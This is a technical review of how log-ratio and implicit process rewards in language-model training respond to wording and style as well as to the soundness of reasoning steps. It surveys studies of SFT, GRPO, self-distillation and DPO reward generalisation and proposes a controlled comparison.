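Lin and colleagues studied conversation, where style is a large part of what training teaches. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement for reasoning. For training problems, the researchers rewrote programming-contest tasks as stories. Their demonstrations follow the intermediate values of a running program. They trained one model on the data with SFT and another with GRPO.

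| Share of positions (%) | Unshifted | Base rank 2 or 3 | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 78.9 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| After GRPO | 95.1 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

The SFT figures are close to those for chat models. The words that shifted most under SFT included "requested", "allowed", "output" and "grid", which describe the task or set out the answer. Under GRPO they included "count", "sum", "total" and "operation". Zhang and colleagues conclude that SFT mostly taught the model how to present solutions, while GRPO adjusted how it computes. Their evidence is a pair of word clouds, with no count of how many shifted tokens belong to each kind. "Algorithm" and "pairs" also appear on the SFT side, and "original" and "real" on the GRPO side.

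Other comparisons agree that reinforcement learning changes a model's token predictions less than SFT does, but they agree less clearly on which kinds of tokens it changes. *SRFT* (2025) reports that SFT altered token probabilities throughout the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas reinforcement learning altered a small subset and left numbers and mathematical statements largely unchanged. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning moved tokens by an average of only 0.98 ranks, and that SFT moved them much further. It describes the tokens moved by reinforcement learning as relevant to the task, but in its mathematics example they include "In", "a" and three cases of "Now" as well as "define", "number" and "add".

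These findings fit together if reinforcement learning mainly changes the choice of what to do next, such as counting or adding, while the digits that follow still come from arithmetic the base model could already do. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) provides the best evidence that such choices matter. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gain from reinforcement learning, and the reverse replacement erased it. So the few places where the two models disagree affect whether a solution succeeds, at least when training used checked answers. The experiment does not show that a higher log-ratio at one of these places means a better choice.

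For rewards learned from demonstrations, the relevant results are those from SFT, which resemble the constructed example. Implicit PRMs are less directly comparable to the models in these studies. An implicit PRM learns from outcome labels, as GRPO does, but its loss can also lower the probability of correct solutions, which a policy trained with reinforcement learning has no reason to do. None of these studies measured the token shifts of an implicit PRM.

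### A model that has seen the answer

One might expect style to matter less if the numerator knew the correct answer. On-policy self-distillation allows a test of this. The same model serves as both numerator and denominator, but in the numerator it has a verified solution in its prompt. The token score is

$$\log\pi(a\mid x,y^{*},y_{<t})-\log\pi(a\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y^{*}$ is the verified solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method and noticed that a small set of stylistic tokens diverged far more than mathematical ones and dominated the training signal. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, measured the imbalance. They sorted tokens into a task group (numerals, operators and mathematical symbols) and a style group (formatting and discourse markers such as "Wait" and "Therefore"). The mean absolute log-ratio was 0.083 for task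 tokens and 0.263 for style tokens.

With the solution in view, the model assigns more probability to shorter, more assertive text and less to hesitation. Pan and colleagues found that training on the score shortened responses too early and, in some methods, became unstable. But a discourse marker like "wait" often introduces a check that finds a mistake, and there it affects the chance of success. A large log-ratio on a style token is therefore not necessarily an error.

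The score in this case is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It measures how much more likely the token becomes given the solution, and equally how strongly the token suggests that solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that training on such a signal favours common responses, and that the token-level version guides the next token without accounting for how it relates to later ones. A correct solution that uses a different method shares little with the one in the prompt, so it receives little credit.

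### Why fine-tuning moves wording so much

The SFT loss itself gives larger updates to surprising tokens. For a demonstrated token with probability $\pi$, one training step raises its logit in proportion to $1-\pi$. In the constructed example, "Therefore" starts at 0.05 and gets a push of 0.95, while the right number starts at 0.90 and gets a push of 0.10. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a demonstration mixes essential reasoning with interchangeable words, formatting habits and occasional errors. The loss treats a low-probability token the same way whether the model can learn something from it or already had a good alternative.

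Several methods reduce the influence of these tokens. DFT weights each token's loss by the model's own probability for it, and ProFit leaves out low-probability tokens. Li and colleagues, who developed SCALE, compare these methods with ordinary SFT by average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0 | 22.0 |
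| Ordinary SFT | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| ProFit | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| DFT | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| SCALE | 43.6 | 36.6 |

Ignoring the least likely tokens added more than 12 points for both models. These tokens also have the most room for a high log-ratio, so a reward computed from ordinary SFT would be highest for learning that, on balance, did not help accuracy here. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of the demonstrators' errors, and it concerns how to train a model, not how to score one. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that larger changes in likelihood are more valuable.

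SCALE also tests the direction of the change. It freezes the completed SFT update and learns how strongly to apply it for each token and each part of the network. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the update, a factor above 1 amplifies it and a negative factor reverses it. Allowing negative factors improved performance in mathematics for all three models tested. In programming, the gains came mostly from factors above 1. Rewarding the log-ratio amplifies the SFT update, so these results support using that reward more for programming than for mathematics. The reported SCALE scores use whichever range of factors scored best on each test, which overstates its lead over DFT.

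### Demonstrations with the wrong content

Credit could also go to the structure of a long solution, in which the solver tries an approach, checks the result, and goes back if the check fails. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned models on long solutions that they had deliberately damaged. Disturbing the structure had a much larger effect on the models' later performance than making the content incorrect or removing the reasoning keywords, which had little effect.

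If models learn about as much from wrong solutions as from right ones, the correctness of the steps can't be the main thing they learn. The log-ratio of such a model would be positive for the habit of checking, which may well improve the reference model's chance of success and so count as progress. But we would have no particular reason to expect a higher log-ratio when the check is valid than when it is not. The keyword result suggests that the habit does not depend on particular words like "wait", so it isn't surface wording either.

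Li and colleagues measured how well the trained models solve problems but did not use them as scorers. An extension would be to train one model on intact solutions and another on damaged ones, and compare their log-ratios on the same sound and faulty steps. If the two models scored the steps alike, the first model's scores would not have come from the correctness of the solutions it was trained on.

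### Rewards that fail on a paraphrase

The preference for particular words could also come from the log-ratio itself, whatever the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) was among the early papers to report that rewards from DPO generalise worse than those of explicit reward models. The explanation came a year later from Razin, Lin and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Illinois, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*

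They analyse what one training step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ does to the reward of some new response $y$. They hold fixed the hidden representation $h$, the vector that the network computes for a text before producing its output. For an explicit model, the change in reward is proportional to

$$\big\langle h(y),\,h(y^+)-h(y^-)\big\rangle.$$

The words matter only through $h$. Two paraphrases with similar representations rise or fall together.

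For a log-ratio, every token $a$ of the new response interacts with every token $b$ of the preferred one. Each pair contributes the inner product of the representations before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\rho=\mathbf 1[a=b]-\pi(a\mid s_b)-\pi(b\mid s_a)+\sum_v\pi(v\mid s_a)\,\pi(v\mid s_b),$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the texts before them. Tokens of the rejected response contribute in the same way with the opposite sign. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are identical. When they differ it can be negative, and it is most negative when each would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms are. Take the position where the reference gives "Therefore" 0.05 and "So" 0.40, and suppose it spreads the remaining probability thinly over many other words. If the preferred response has "Therefore" there, the coefficient is +1.06 for "Therefore" and −0.29 for "So".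 Training on one wording lowers the reward of the other, even though they mean the same.

In an extreme case, training does not improve how the log-ratio ranks unseen tokens. If every response is a single token and the representations stay fixed, each training step changes the log-ratio of every unseen token by the same amount for a given prompt. Their ranking therefore never changes, and accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their representations separate good responses from bad ones.

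The experiments trained all the parameters. In one, the prompts asked whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred responses expressed agreement in four hand-written forms, and the rejected responses expressed disagreement in four others. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the log-ratio models were right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore moved the paraphrases' log-ratio rewards in the wrong direction, as the negative coefficients predict.

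A larger comparison used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models learned either from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, or from RewardMATH, which pairs correct with incorrect solutions.

| Training data and test | Explicit (%) | Log-ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, new examples from the same set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
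| Chat, tested on mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics, new examples from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics, tested on another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics, tested on chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In mathematics, the log-ratio models ranked new examples from their own set almost perfectly but performed close to chance on another set. They had apparently learned something specific to the first set's text. However, the second set isn't a controlled paraphrase of the first, so differences in the problems or the kinds of error could also contribute to the gap. The third row shows the opposite result, with the log-ratio models about 10 points ahead when chat models judged mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave open why this happens.

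They also ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained when they left out the reference model, and when they let the explicit models use the representations of all the intermediate tokens. They also found that a log-ratio model can learn to recognise correct responses without being able to write them, which counts against the idea that its job is harder because the same network must do both. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of points that visit every point once and are easy to check but hard to find. The log-ratio models recognised correct routes in new examples 99.3% of the time, yet never produced a correct one.

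This evidence comes from whole responses. The coefficients describe single tokens, so the same effect should occur inside a step, but nobody has yet run the paraphrase test on steps. Explicit reward models also have surface weaknesses. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had explicit reward models choose among 16 solutions without the problem statement. Average accuracy over four sets was 66.1%, compared with 66.5% when the problem statement was included and 64.4% without any selection. The reward models were mostly judging whether a solution looked coherent.

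### Can labels, references or updates remove the wording?

When outcome labels are available, defenders of these rewards have a good answer to the "Therefore" example. If right and wrong solutions use "Therefore" equally often, the updates to the word cancel, and only the number distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

The cancellation is less reliable when the word is correlated with success. Suppose that solutions from a given prefix succeed half the time overall but 60% of the time after "Therefore". The ideal outcome-trained ratio then gives the word a reward of $\ln(0.6/0.5)=0.18$. This reward is justified at that prefix, because the model samples its next token at random from its probabilities, so only the choice of word can explain the higher success rate. But a network learns from many problems at once. If the model writes "Therefore" more often on easy problems, the word is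 also correlated with success across problems, and may receive a reward that isn't justified at any single prefix. DPO removes the effect of difficulty by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and PRIME reduces it by filtering out very easy and very hard problems.

The token-shift studies support this reply indirectly, since training on checked answers shifts fewer tokens and possibly more relevant ones. The RewardMATH result counts against it, because those models learned from labelled correct and incorrect solutions, yet their accuracy didn't carry over to other mathematical text. The weak performance of released implicit PRMs on ProcessBench also suggests that training on outcome labels removes the demonstrators' habits but doesn't teach a scorer to recognise a faulty step.

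Another solution is to use a reference model with the same style as the other model, which shrinks the authorship term. If the reference gave "Therefore" a probability of 0.55 and "So" 0.22, the words would score 0.09 and −0.10. With the same scores for the numbers as before, the right answer after "So" would total −0.04 and the wrong answer after "Therefore" −0.42, so the right answer would rank higher.

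Pan and colleagues tried a version of this in self-distillation. They prompted the model once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, presenting each as the reference solution, and subtracted one of each token's two log-probabilities from the other. Both prompts encourage direct, confident writing, so much of the stylistic effect cancels. The tokens with the largest scores were then more often mathematical. They used these scores to scale each token's share of the outcome reward, but not to change its sign. Their method beat GRPO and earlier self-distillation methods on mathematics and logic puzzles, and responses kept their length.

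The same idea has an attractive ideal form with two tuned models, although none of the papers here derives it for this purpose. Let the numerator be the reference model conditioned on success and the denominator the same model conditioned on failure. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,\text{right})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,\text{wrong})}=\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s,a)}-\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}.$$

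A token's score is the change in the log-odds of success, so a word that is equally common in right and wrong solutions from the same prefix scores zero. In practice, both models would be approximations, and any difference in style between the right and wrong training solutions would affect the scores.

For rewards from demonstrations, the available fix is to use a later checkpoint of the same SFT run as the reference, as in Dense-Path REINFORCE. In Zhang and colleagues' SFT run on Qwen3-8B, the loss fell from 0.92 to about 0.45 in the first 400 of 1,495 steps and then only to 0.38, while scores on reasoning tests stopped improving after about 800 steps. These curves suggest that a reference from the halfway point would cancel most of the learned format, but also most of the improvement in reasoning. The remaining ratio could reflect either, so a closer reference reduces the stylistic reward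 without necessarily making the reward more accurate.

A simpler approach is to cap large scores. Zhao and colleagues cap each vocabulary entry's contribution to their loss so that stylistic tokens can't dominate. *When Clipping Reverses Correction* (2026) finds that the cap also changes the direction in which training corrects the model. This can happen because training doesn't directly raise the probability of a token above the cap, but still raises the probabilities of tokens below it. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so the capped token becomes less likely, even though the teacher gives it a higher probability than the model does.

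The least supported reply is that the scorer can be updated during reinforcement learning, as in PRIME. In principle, this stops a policy from gaining reward from a phrase for long. Once the policy writes "Therefore" in every solution, the word appears as often in failures as in successes, so further outcome labels provide no basis for rewarding it. But Cui and colleagues' evidence for updating concerns whole responses, and nobody has reported how the rewards of style tokens and faulty steps change over a PRIME run. Dense-Path REINFORCE keeps both scoring models fixed, so this reply doesn't apply to it.

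### A comparison that would separate the two readings

No existing test repeats the constructed example with real reasoning steps. ProcessBench has sound and faulty steps, but it doesn't include the same steps in different wording. The paraphrase experiment changes the wording of responses that have no reasoning steps. RM-Bench varies correctness and style independently, but only for complete responses, and its styles differ mainly in length and formatting.

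To separate the effects of soundness and style, one would take a correct step in the demonstrators' own wording and change only its content to introduce a fluent error, such as applying Eliza's overtime rate to all 45 hours. One would then rewrite both versions in words the demonstrators seldom use, keeping the lengths similar, and have people confirm that the meaning is unchanged. All four versions would be scored with the same log-ratio. The effect of soundness is the average score of the two correct versions minus that of the two faulty ones. The effect of style is the average score of the two versions in the demonstrators' wording minus that of the two rewrites. In the constructed example, these effects are 0.6 and 3.2, respectively.

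The share of cases in which the faulty step in familiar wording gets a higher log-ratio than the sound step in unfamiliar wording would be more informative than either average, because it measures how often reinforcement learning would receive the wrong signal. This share should be near zero if the log-ratio tracks soundness and near 100% if it tracks wording.

Repeating the comparison with different pairs of models would test the replies. The effect of wording should be smaller when training uses outcome labels instead of demonstrations, and when the two models have similar styles. With an online scorer, scoring the same steps at several points in training would show whether the effect declines.

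Rewarding wording may sometimes be justified, because a clearer phrase can make the next step easier. One can test for this by sampling completions from each of the four versions. If the reference model succeeds equally often after both wordings of a sound step, any difference between their scores comes from authorship.
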